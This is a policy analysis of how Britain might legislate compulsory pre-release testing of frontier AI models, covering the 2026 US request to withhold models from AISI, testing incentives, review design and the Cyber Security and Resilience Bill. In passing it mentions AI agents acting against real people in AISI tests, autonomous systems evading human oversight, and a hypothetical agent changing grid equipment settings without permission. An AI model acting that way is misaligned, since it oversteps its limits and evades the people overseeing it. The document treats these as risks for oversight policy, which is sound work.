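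On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

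Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the Politico story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names these as models that the request affected. If that is right, the delay left AISI no chance to test them before release.

| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
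| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not; Anthropic did not confirm |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly not; OpenAI did not confirm |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | Yes |

The White House reversed its position in October. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, reporting that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The Straits Times reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately replied to Reuters' questions.

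Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper stories, but AISI went 40 days without normal access to Anthropic's new models, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The restored access was for unreleased models, so it did not by itself give AISI any that had launched in the meantime. It still had some effect, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release the following month.

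### Company choice or American pressure

A British statute would work well against a company that skips testing to save time, since the company would have to weigh a penalty against a few weeks' head start. It would work much less well if a company withheld a model on its own government's orders, because the company would face demands from two governments and its own controls its headquarters, staff and export licences.

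Most of the evidence suggests that the US government was behind the loss of access in September. The request came from the White House, an official there described it as standing policy, a British official confirmed it, and access returned when the White House reversed its position. Three weeks before Politico's story, Anthropic's statement on Mythos 5.1 had tied wider access to talks with the US government. The June export restrictions had also given Anthropic recent reason to expect trouble if it refused.

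OpenAI, however, gave AISI a more dangerous model than most, GPT-6 Astra, in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. US agencies may have finished testing OpenAI's model sooner, the White House may have treated the two companies differently, or Anthropic may have been more cautious than it needed to be. Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" them to stop sharing, while The Straits Times describes a request. Neither company had to launch when it did, and Anthropic could have delayed Mythos 5.1 until both governments had tested it.

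Another possible motive is that AISI had recently embarrassed Anthropic. On 4 August the institute published its account of Mythos 5's misbehaviour in the July tests, and four weeks later Anthropic launched the next Mythos model without involving AISI. No evidence connects the two events, and what the two organisations did later is evidence against a grudge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report that AISI hosted on its site, so both were still working on the incident after Anthropic withheld the model.

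The September episode is therefore mainly a case of foreign pressure, whereas the slow start in 2024 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro release look like the companies' own decisions. But the voluntary system made the pressure easier to apply, because a company had no legal duty to Britain to cite in response to a White House request and little to lose by agreeing. With a duty in place, it could at least have told American officials that sharing the model was a condition of doing business in Britain. This would have helped against a request, but not against an export ban like the one in June, which made access for foreigners unlawful.

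The White House's demand to test models first was consistent with the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. The Bletchley summit made governments responsible for overseeing tests of models developed in their own countries. Under the Seoul text, American companies were to consider evaluations from bodies that their own government deemed appropriate.

### Why a company might skip a test

Even without American pressure, a company can have a reason to avoid testing, though it would prefer its rivals to be tested. A simple game shows why. Two competing developers each decide whether to submit their next model to AISI. The invented numbers represent what the launch is worth to each company.

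| | Rival submits | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company submits** | 8 for each | 4 for the company, 10 for its rival |
| **Company skips** | 10 for the company, 4 for its rival | 5 for each |

If two competing companies both submit their models for testing, they launch a little later, with safer products and more trust from customers. If only one skips testing, it gets to market first and takes business from the other. If both skip, neither gains a lead, and both lose the benefits of testing.

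If its rival submits a model for testing, a company gets 8 by submitting and 10 by skipping. If the rival skips, the company gets 4 by submitting and 5 by skipping. Skipping is a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 5, when they could have had 8 by both submitting. This prisoner's dilemma is the main theoretical argument for a legal duty, because companies that would all prefer universal testing may still fail to achieve it voluntarily.

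Suppose that a law imposes a penalty for skipping testing. The expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a rival submits its model, skipping is worth 10 minus the expected penalty, so submitting is better once the expected penalty is above 2. If the rival skips, the threshold is 1. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes submitting the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, each company would submit only if the other did not, so a weak law might result in only one of the two models being tested.

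The chance of collecting a fine matters as much as its size. If Britain could collect from a foreign developer only one time in four, the fine would have to be more than 8 points for the expected penalty to exceed 2. The whole launch is worth 8 points when both companies submit.

Opponents of a law can reply that these payoffs understate the benefits of submitting. AISI tests models at no charge, using experts whom companies struggle to hire, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its tests before deployment with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer that submits can also tell banks and governments that AISI has examined its model. If such benefits add more than 2 points to the payoff from submitting, beyond any already included in the 8, a company will submit without a law, because a reward for submitting affects its choice in the same way as a penalty for skipping.

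Companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose two rivals each keep submitting their models for testing until the other skips, and then never submit again. A company that skips today gains 2 points now and loses 3 on every later launch, so submitting is worthwhile if it values its next launch at least 40% as highly as the present one. Most firms with a steady flow of products would easily meet that threshold, but a company might not if it believed the next model would decide the whole race.

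Much of the record supports the optimists. The basic game predicts that nobody submits, but Narayan said in August that AISI had early access to almost every Western frontier model. OpenAI still submitted GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after Anthropic had skipped testing. At least for OpenAI, submitting seems to have been worthwhile whatever its main rival did, so the payoffs in the table cannot be right for every launch.

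But the benefits of submitting models to AISI are less certain than they seem. Companies can get expert testing elsewhere, so they need AISI only for what other testers cannot provide. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI, it could point to METR's work on the model. Submitting can also hurt a company's reputation, since AISI publishes unflattering results, as it did for Mythos 5. And companies seem to have faced few consequences for withholding models or sharing them late. Google's late sharing of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to an open letter five months later, and when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the British government responded publicly by praising its collaboration with the company.

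The two-company game also leaves out the US government, which can make submitting less attractive. Suppose AISI's testing is worth 3 points to a company, enough for it to submit without a law. If the White House then objects, and the company would lose 4 points by defying it, submitting while the rival submits is worth 7 points (8 plus 3, minus 4) and skipping is worth 10. The UK would then need a penalty of more than 3 points to get the company to submit.

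On this reasoning, a modest penalty would probably have been enough to make Google give AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro on time, since Google was willing to share the model and did so too late. For Mythos 5.1, the penalty would have had to outweigh the consequences of defying an administration that had cut off Anthropic's foreign users three months earlier.

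## How a compulsory review would run, from submission to decision

Parliament can penalise a company for skipping a review only if the law defines that review. The law would have to specify which models need one, what the developer hands over, who does the testing and what happens if the testers object.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives the fullest list of what Britain lacks. The ten items include powers of access, independent verification, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment. The MPs made recommendations on each, but do not expect any single approach to be enough. They think Britain may also need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

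Other proposals call for a regulator from the start. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A year earlier, Ritchie and colleagues had proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes the toughest of these schemes, requiring companies to hold licences to train large models, run large data centres and build applications on a licensed model.

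### Which models need a review

The simplest trigger for a review is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and there is little room for dispute afterwards. ControlAI sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ritchie and colleagues suggest either 10²⁶, which was more than any released model had used when they wrote, or a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest at the time.

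A fixed compute threshold would go out of date quickly. According to the same paper, the compute used to train the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024, or about fourfold a year. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier would be a tenth of the frontier level after about 19 months, and the law would then cover many models that nobody calls frontier.

The moving line has a different fault, because a model can drop out of the law when a rival trains a larger one. Suppose the largest model used 10²⁷ operations, so the law covers everything above 10²⁶. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the line rises to 5 × 10²⁶. A model that used 2 × 10²⁶ is no longer covered, though it is no safer than before. Developers may not even know where the line is, since their rivals often keep these figures secret. A regulator could publish the line every few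 months and continue to cover any model already under the law.

Compute is only a stand-in for danger. A company can train a small model well, or let a finished model reason for longer when it answers, and a threshold on training compute misses both. Ritchie and colleagues would therefore add other measures, such as a model's training data, how many people use it and whether it has particularly dangerous capabilities.

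Capability tests measure something closer to what Parliament cares about, but someone has to run them before anyone knows whether the law requires a model to be tested. In practice, developers would run a standard set of tests and report any score above a threshold, which gives them a reason to score low. The Ada Lovelace Institute has warned that developers could game both benchmarks and red teaming (attempts by experts to make a model misbehave), according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

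Parliament could also let ministers name the companies. Labour's manifesto came close to this with its reference to a "handful of companies". Companies on the list would know for certain that they were covered, but a newcomer, or a small firm that retrains someone else's open-weight model, could stay off it until an official noticed.

These triggers work better together. Compute is a simple first filter that developers can apply themselves, and reported test scores would identify smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. Ministers would still need a power to designate a model that met neither trigger. Companies would dislike that power because they could not predict its use, but without it Parliament would have to amend the law each time new technology fell outside the existing triggers.

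ControlAI's licence for data centres shows how a badly placed threshold can cover too many operators. The licence would apply to facilities and cloud providers operating above 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre running continuously at that speed would take more than three years to reach the 10²⁵ operations that require a training licence. The rule might help officials find someone who splits a training run across many small sites, but it would also oblige many operators with no part in frontier AI to track their hardware and check their customers.

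### Updates, published weights and models in internal use

Companies often change their models, so a law has to distinguish an update from a new model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers enter each qualifying model in a national register before deployment, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The register would group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable model on each measure.

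Six months between corrections may be fine for a register, but it is too long for a safety review. OpenAI began describing always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra 26 days after the model's launch. But if every change needed a full review, testers would spend their time on trivial updates. ControlAI's proposal would avoid this by automatically approving applications that do not significantly upgrade the model's capabilities.

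That leaves someone to decide which changes are significant, and the developer knows most about the change and has most to gain from calling it minor. It also misses changes to safeguards. If a company loosens its cyber filter, the model's capabilities stay the same but its customers can do more damage. A statute could avoid some of these arguments by listing changes that always need a new review, such as giving the model new tools, letting it work unsupervised for longer or weakening a safeguard that the last review relied on.

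For open-weight models, publishing the weights has to trigger the review, even if the company has offered the same model through its own servers for months. The Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a capability that a developer restricts to vetted customers in spring could be free to download by autumn.

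Reviewers would have to judge an open-weight model without its safeguards, because somebody will remove them. Most of the usual conditions would also be useless, because a developer cannot vet the customers or monitor the use of a model that runs on other people's computers. Reviewers would therefore mainly be deciding whether the weights should be released, and perhaps when.

Internal use is the hardest case. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. AISI thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*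 (2026).

If review began at public release, such a model would already have helped to build its successor. The committee's list includes weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment. Of the British schemes, ControlAI's would start earliest, requiring a developer to get a licence before training a model above the threshold. At that stage there is no model to test, so the regulator would be judging a plan. A later trigger, such as the first time staff let the model work unsupervised on the company's own code, would give testers a model to examine. But the reviewer would depend on the company or a whistleblower to report that this had happened.

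### What the developer hands over

Under the register that McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would identify themselves and state whether the model's weights are public. They would report the model's size, its training compute, and the amount and origin of its data, and describe its design and hardware in general terms. They would also describe their security, their own test results and how they monitor the model after launch. This information would help officials establish who is responsible for a model, but it might not show them whether the model is safe to release.

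A reviewer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under ControlAI's plan, nobody should develop or deploy a system unless someone can make a robust safety case about its capabilities of concern. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would similarly require the developer to prove that its system is suitable for release.

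A developer might claim that a novice could not use its new model to break into a hospital's network. It might argue that the model lacks the skill, that safeguards would block the request, or that the company would spot the attempt and cut the user off in time. Each argument needs different evidence and a different kind of access. To check the first, testers need a version with the safeguards off. To check the second, they need the version that customers will get and enough time to attack it. To check the third, they need to see the monitoring system work, because testing the model alone can't show that it does.

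So a law could tie the depth of access to the developer's own argument. A company that relied only on its model's lack of skill would not have to open its monitoring to inspection, but it would have to let testers fine-tune the model, because a model that gains a skill after a day's extra training did not really lack it. This is narrower than a general right of access, and a company would find it harder to object that testers were searching for problems without a specific reason. The drawback is that the company would choose where the testers look, so a reviewer would still need a reserve power to ask for more.

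The committee rightly counts missing safety evidence and missing verification as separate gaps, because a developer can submit a thousand pages of results that no outsider has reproduced.

Secrecy would cause disputes at this stage. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redaction is reasonable, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people defeat it. A statute could let companies argue for keeping material from the public but not let them withhold it from the reviewer. The reviewer would then become an attractive target for spies, which is a good reason to leave the weights on the developer's own machines and test them over a secure connection.

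The law must also say when the statutory clock starts. If it starts on submission, a company can send an incomplete file and use up the review period. If it starts when the reviewer is satisfied with the file, an overworked reviewer can delay it by repeatedly asking for more documents. Parliament could give officials a few working days to list what is missing, after which the clock would start even if they still considered the file incomplete.

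### Who does the testing

AISI is the obvious candidate to run the tests. For some tests there is hardly an alternative, because judging whether a model helps with a biological weapon takes knowledge that governments do not want to spread. McKernon and colleagues would keep even a simple register in government hands, with as little outsourcing as possible.

Britain does have private testers, however. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for domestic firms that evaluate AI for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers, would then certify the firms that met them. Their proposal is meant for government purchasing, but a compulsory review could use the same certified firms. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's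 free testing software, which would make it easier to compare firms' results.

Enthusiasm for using private testing firms is partly commercial. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that, given suitable policies, testing and certifying AI could be worth almost £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030. The Commons committee hopes that Britain will export these services. Neither is a reason to trust a firm's verdict on a model. A tester that depends on a few developers for its income has a motive to please them, and developers have a motive to hire the most lenient tester. A regulator could weaken both motives by choosing the tester, billing the developer and having AISI repeat a sample of the tests.

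When Burnham set out his principle of independent verification, he suggested another arrangement, with experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Embedded testers could follow a model through training and internal use, and might find a flaw months before the company submitted the model for review. But they would work every day alongside the people they were checking, mostly in California, where they would need the company's consent or the US government's cooperation.

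A sensible split would give accredited firms the tests that another firm can repeat, leave weapons-related work with the state, and use embedded staff where a company agrees. Whether Britain has enough testers depends on money and recruitment. Test results should be only part of the decision. Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told ITPro that regulators should be wary of basing policy decisions on evaluations alone.

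### What the reviewer can decide, and how safe is safe enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal includes a power to set conditions for release. A regulator might let a company launch a model to vetted customers first, or without the tool that caused the problem, or with closer monitoring for three months. Advice alone would leave the decision with the company, and a regulator that could only approve or refuse a model would hesitate to refuse, because blocking a product that millions of people want is a drastic step. The regulator would probably set conditions far more often than it refused a release.

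Whatever powers the reviewer has, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the absence of official definitions first among its ten gaps, and concludes that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised the same problem in 2025. Its five proposed tests for an AI bill included who decides what "safe AI" means and how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

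ControlAI would prohibit any AI from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, leaving its designated environment, or improving or developing other AI systems. Bans are easy to understand, and they spare the regulator from weighing a catastrophe against a company's profits. But according to AISI's letter, companies already use AI to build their next models, so the last ban, read literally, would put them in breach on the day it took effect. ControlAI may well intend that, but ministers who want Britain to keep its access to frontier models would see it as a reason to reject the plan.

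Under a principles-based regulator, such as the one Ritchie and colleagues propose, the law sets an outcome, for example that a developer must take adequate steps to prevent serious misuse, and the company chooses how to achieve it. This suits a technology whose tests go out of date in months, but it is less well suited to launch decisions, because someone must still decide on a short deadline whether the steps taken for a particular model are adequate. Companies would have to guess at first what counts as adequate, then learn from published guidance and the regulator's early decisions.

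Officials could also assess how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, since blocking it protects nobody if an equally capable one is free to download. But open models are only a few months behind on cyber tasks, so each release raises the baseline and makes the next model's addition look small. A regulator could approve a series of such models and end up allowing a large total increase in what attackers can do. It would need to measure some risks against a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with the tools of a given year.

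The burden of proof may decide more cases than any of these standards. Suppose Parliament ruled that an agent must not take a seriously harmful action more than once in 10,000 tasks, and testers watch 300 independent tasks without seeing one. If the true rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, they would need to watch about 30,000 tasks without seeing a seriously harmful action. At $168 per task, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest cyber range, that would cost about $5 million. OpenAI could afford it, but somebody would also have to check what the agent did in each task.

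After 300 clean tasks, nobody knows whether the model meets the standard. The regulator must refuse the release if the developer has to show that the model meets it, but the release goes ahead if the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous. Tests for rare behaviour will normally be this inconclusive, so the decision will depend on who carries the burden of proof.

### A flaw on day 18

Suppose the law gives the reviewer 30 days for a compulsory review, and a developer submits a model 25 days before its planned launch. On day 18, someone finds a way round the safeguards that makes the model write working attacks on hospital software. Engineers need ten days to repair the fault and testers need another four to check the repair, so the model will be ready on day 32.

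| | Duty to notify | Compulsory review without a veto | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 18, discovery | Only the developer or a tester it has hired can find the flaw | Official testers tell the developer | Official testers tell the developer |
| Day 25, planned launch | The company may launch with the flaw | The company must wait | The company must wait, unless the regulator allows a limited launch |
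| Day 28, repair ready | The company repairs the live product | Testers start checking the repair | Testers start checking the repair |
| Day 30, legal deadline | None applies | The company may launch with an unchecked repair | The regulator must refuse or let the release go ahead |
| Day 32, check finished | No official check takes place | A company that waited launches a checked model | The regulator can approve the full launch |

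Under a duty to notify, officials would have received the file before anyone knew of the flaw. Unless the law also requires corrections before launch, the entry could stay wrong for up to six months under the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose. An honest company would correct it at once and probably delay the launch, but one racing a rival could launch on day 25 and expose the public to the flaw for three days.

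The review without a veto prevents the launch on day 25, but its deadline falls two days before the testers finish. Parliament could let the clock pause during a repair. It would stop on day 18 with 12 days left and restart on day 28, giving the testers until day 40, when they need only until day 32. But if officials decide when a repair is good enough to restart the clock, they can hold a model back indefinitely, which gives them a veto that Parliament never voted for. The developer should therefore have the right to restart the clock.

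Where approval is compulsory, the deadline affects the regulator more than the company. If a check is unfinished on day 30, the regulator must choose between refusing a model that may be fine and approving one that may not be. A cautious regulator will refuse, so a short deadline could produce more refusals without making reviews faster. The regulator could avoid this choice by approving a model with conditions. For example, it could allow a launch on day 25 with the model's coding tools switched off, then allow the tools on day 32.

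For a model that the company hosts, notification would leave the public exposed for three days, while approval would delay the release by seven. Reasonable people could prefer either. If the company instead publishes the weights on day 25, the repair on day 28 won't fix the copies that people have already downloaded, and the exposure has no end. The case for a power to stop a release is therefore much stronger when the weights will be published.

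The difference also grows if the problem is a capability that the developer can't quickly make safe. Without a veto, the developer could release the model on day 30 with an adverse finding on record. Under an approval regime, it would have to wait until its safeguards satisfied the regulator.

After one delay like this, a developer would submit its next model 40 days before the planned launch. A similar flaw would then not delay the launch, but the testers would be working on a less finished version.

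### Appeals, penalties and checks after launch

A company blocked from launching a model will want to appeal. In judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a public body in court, judges mainly consider whether officials acted lawfully, and they would not decide whether the model was safe. An appeal on safety would need a tribunal with technical members. The tribunal would also have to rule quickly, because a company could replace the model before winning the right to sell it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two and a half months.

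ControlAI would give an AI Security Board the power to set thresholds and order the shutdown of models and applications, with a Scientific Advisory Group to inform it. Neither body could fairly hear appeals against the board's orders. A company would have to comply with a shutdown order while appealing it, because the order would be pointless if it took effect only after the last hearing.

McKernon and colleagues propose fines set as a percentage of a developer's annual turnover, but they would rely mainly on the developer's customers to enforce registration. Businesses that use frontier models would have to check that each one is on the register. A British bank could then refuse to build on an unregistered model and cite the law as its reason, so the developer would lose business even if the government never collected a fine. The same rule could apply to models that have skipped a review.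 The heaviest penalties should probably go to companies that submit false evidence, since a false safety case can undermine every later stage of the review.

Testers would struggle to detect that kind of lie, but employees are much better placed to do so. On 13 October 2026, MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's November list includes weak protection for whistleblowers and the absence of mandatory incident reporting. Under Burnham's principle of transparency, developers should also report incidents rapidly. These duties are a small burden compared with a month of testing, and they would remain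 useful after launch, when millions of users start doing things no tester thought of.

A review could even weaken safety if companies treated a pass as the end of their responsibility. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers already have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Official approval could also help developers avoid liability, because they would point out in court that the state had examined the model and let it through. The statutory duty to prevent harm that the Commons committee has in mind would help, provided the law did not accept a completed review as a defence.

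### Should AISI hold the powers?

The government has been reluctant to make AISI a regulator. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give it binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described AISI's commitment to scientific research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The Tony Blair Institute judges that many of those regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to do so.

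There is also a good argument for acting earlier, when models are developed. Ritchie and colleagues point out that developers, unlike their customers, can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests. Rules for both development and use are normal in other fields. For example, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly.

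ControlAI would make AISI the regulator. The people who can find a flaw on day 18 already work there, and Britain has too few of them to staff two organisations. If AISI also had a regulator's powers, it could act the same afternoon without first explaining the problem to another body. ControlAI adds that the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body, in its response to an official action plan on AI, though a statutory body need not be a regulator.

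One argument against making AISI the regulator is that companies would be less candid with it. An engineer may tell a research partner informally about a worrying result, but would call a lawyer before telling an inspector who can block the launch. The two roles can also conflict, because AISI helps companies repair their safeguards and, as a regulator, would have to judge repairs that its own staff had suggested. And if AISI had been the regulator during the July incident, when agents acted against real people in AISI's own tests, it might have had to investigate itself.

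Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more, but as a research centre and the anchor for a market of private testers. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. Licensing would require case officers, lawyers and inspectors, and the technical staff would inevitably spend some of their time writing evidence for appeals.

A new regulator would not automatically solve this, and its supporters want different kinds of regulator. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules across the whole supply chain. The committee's concerns include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. Reviewing the release of a few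 frontier models a year would be a small part of that regulator's work, and it might struggle to keep specialists in cyber-offence or biology. Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator with a much narrower job.

A separate regulator could also preserve the gap between identifying a risk and preventing it, which the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises. According to MLex's summary, the institute thinks AISI has built world-class technical capacity but is disconnected from regulatory action. If AISI found the flaw on day 18 and the regulator spent a week reading about it, the gap would still be there. Parliament could close it by giving AISI's findings legal effect, for instance by requiring the regulator to give a written decision within three days of a report of a serious flaw.

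Britain already separates these roles in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out what went wrong and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces rules. The Commons committee says that AISI is not a regulator and that the government must answer to Parliament for the risks society accepts, which points towards a similar division for AI. Under that division, ministers would set the standard in public, a regulator would apply it to each model, and AISI would do the testing.

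The value of this separation depends on the power in question. AISI could hold a right to demand models for testing without becoming a licensing authority, because that right involves little judgement about who may sell what. But whoever can refuse a release will face lawsuits from developers and pressure from ministers, and AISI's scientists would do their work better if someone else dealt with both.

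## What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers demand

The government opposes a general duty to test frontier models, but in October 2026 it used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to ask Parliament for some powers over the companies that make them. Ministers had introduced the bill a year earlier to protect electricity, water, hospitals and other essential services from cyberattacks. The bill would not create a clearing house, and it would apply to a developer mainly because an essential service relies on its technology. The developer of a model that no such service uses could probably release it without a regulator contacting it.

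### A bill about essential services

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are Britain's only cyber security rules that cover several sectors. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, the bill would extend them to data centres, managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' IT) and large load controllers, which can raise or lower electricity demand remotely. Regulators would get new powers to gather information and recover their costs, and ministers could add further sectors.

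The bill would also let regulators designate "critical suppliers" and impose security duties on them directly. One example is a company that processes a hospital's blood tests. If hackers disable that company, the hospital may have to cancel operations even if its own computers are well protected. Narayan told MPs in February that size was an imperfect proxy for risk and that these provisions could catch smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

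In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, the minister says the government deliberately kept the bill's scope narrow to focus on services whose failure would pose an imminent threat to life. He says other businesses should protect themselves too, but the government needed assurances about these services.

This design fits an AI developer awkwardly because the ordinary duties concern the security of a supplier's own computer systems. A developer could protect its servers well and still supply a model that deletes a customer's files or acts outside its instructions.

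Campaigners and parliamentarians raised AI long before October. In January, PauseAI UK (2026) sent MPs evidence on the risks of autonomous systems. In February, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment on reporting incidents in which machine-learning systems had failed in ways new to their sector, including cases where somebody had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Eight months later, Narayan said the government was considering near-miss reporting.

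ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* describes a tougher backbench proposal, which would have allowed regulations giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres use or deploy, in an emergency. Because this power would stop systems that are already running, it would be useful against an out-of-control agent but would come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

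In August the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to test whether the bill's definition of a "relevant digital service" included large language models and chatbots. Her wording, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), added AI products to that definition, which would have brought their providers under the regulations directly, whether or not an essential service depended on them. This route would have been broader than supplier designation, though still designed for cyber security.

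### The October announcement and the clause

Most of what the government announced on 12 October needed no new law. In a written statement to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) extended a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 departments. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting directly to the prime minister was leading the wider work. Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under its voluntary arrangements.

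On the bill, Narayan said only that the government was considering how to strengthen the regime against AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, which the Cabinet Office described as autonomous systems evading human oversight. He gave three examples of what ministers might address: how to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigate AI incidents so that others could learn from them. None of these would require developers to submit a model for testing before release.

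A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

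Smith describes a much stronger power. She writes that the government could inspect foreign companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, and that politicians could impose sanctions on companies that refused. Her article is an opinion piece against the clause and gives the widest reading of it. The two descriptions could still fit the same wording, because finding out why an agent broke into a water company's systems may well require inspecting the developer and testing the model. They differ on whether ministers would need an incident, or something like one, before making such demands.

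On the narrower reading, the clause adds little more than a duty to report and explain incidents, while Smith reads it as a form of compelled access. Neither reading would require every frontier developer to submit its models and wait.

As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches of the ordinary duties. A developer with annual worldwide turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined up to £800 million. Whether an AI developer that refused to test a model would face the same maximum depends on how ministers apply the new power.

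Under government amendments from August, ministers who consider a technology a national security risk could ban essential services from using it, or order them to remove, disable or modify products already installed (Howse, 2026, *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks*). Such an order would go to the British customer, so it could take effect even if the foreign developer ignored the UK government, but the customer would lose the model.

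Companies asked for sensitive test results would also want to know who else could see them. Telecompaper reports that the government planned to limit international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An American developer's secrets could therefore still reach US or EU authorities.

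### An energy company and its AI supplier

Smith gives the example of an energy company whose use of an AI model could bring the model's developer into the bill's scope as a critical supplier. Suppose a company that runs part of the electricity network uses agents built on a frontier model to forecast demand and schedule repairs. An agent changes the settings on equipment it has no permission to control. Engineers reverse the change before anybody loses power, and the regulator wants to know whether it could happen again.

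| Step | Who decides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The network company comes under the regulations | Parliament and ministers | Existing law, which already covers large energy companies |
| The developer becomes a critical supplier | The regulator | Its judgement of how much damage a failure could do |
| Duties concerning AI take effect | Ministers | Later regulations, after consultation |
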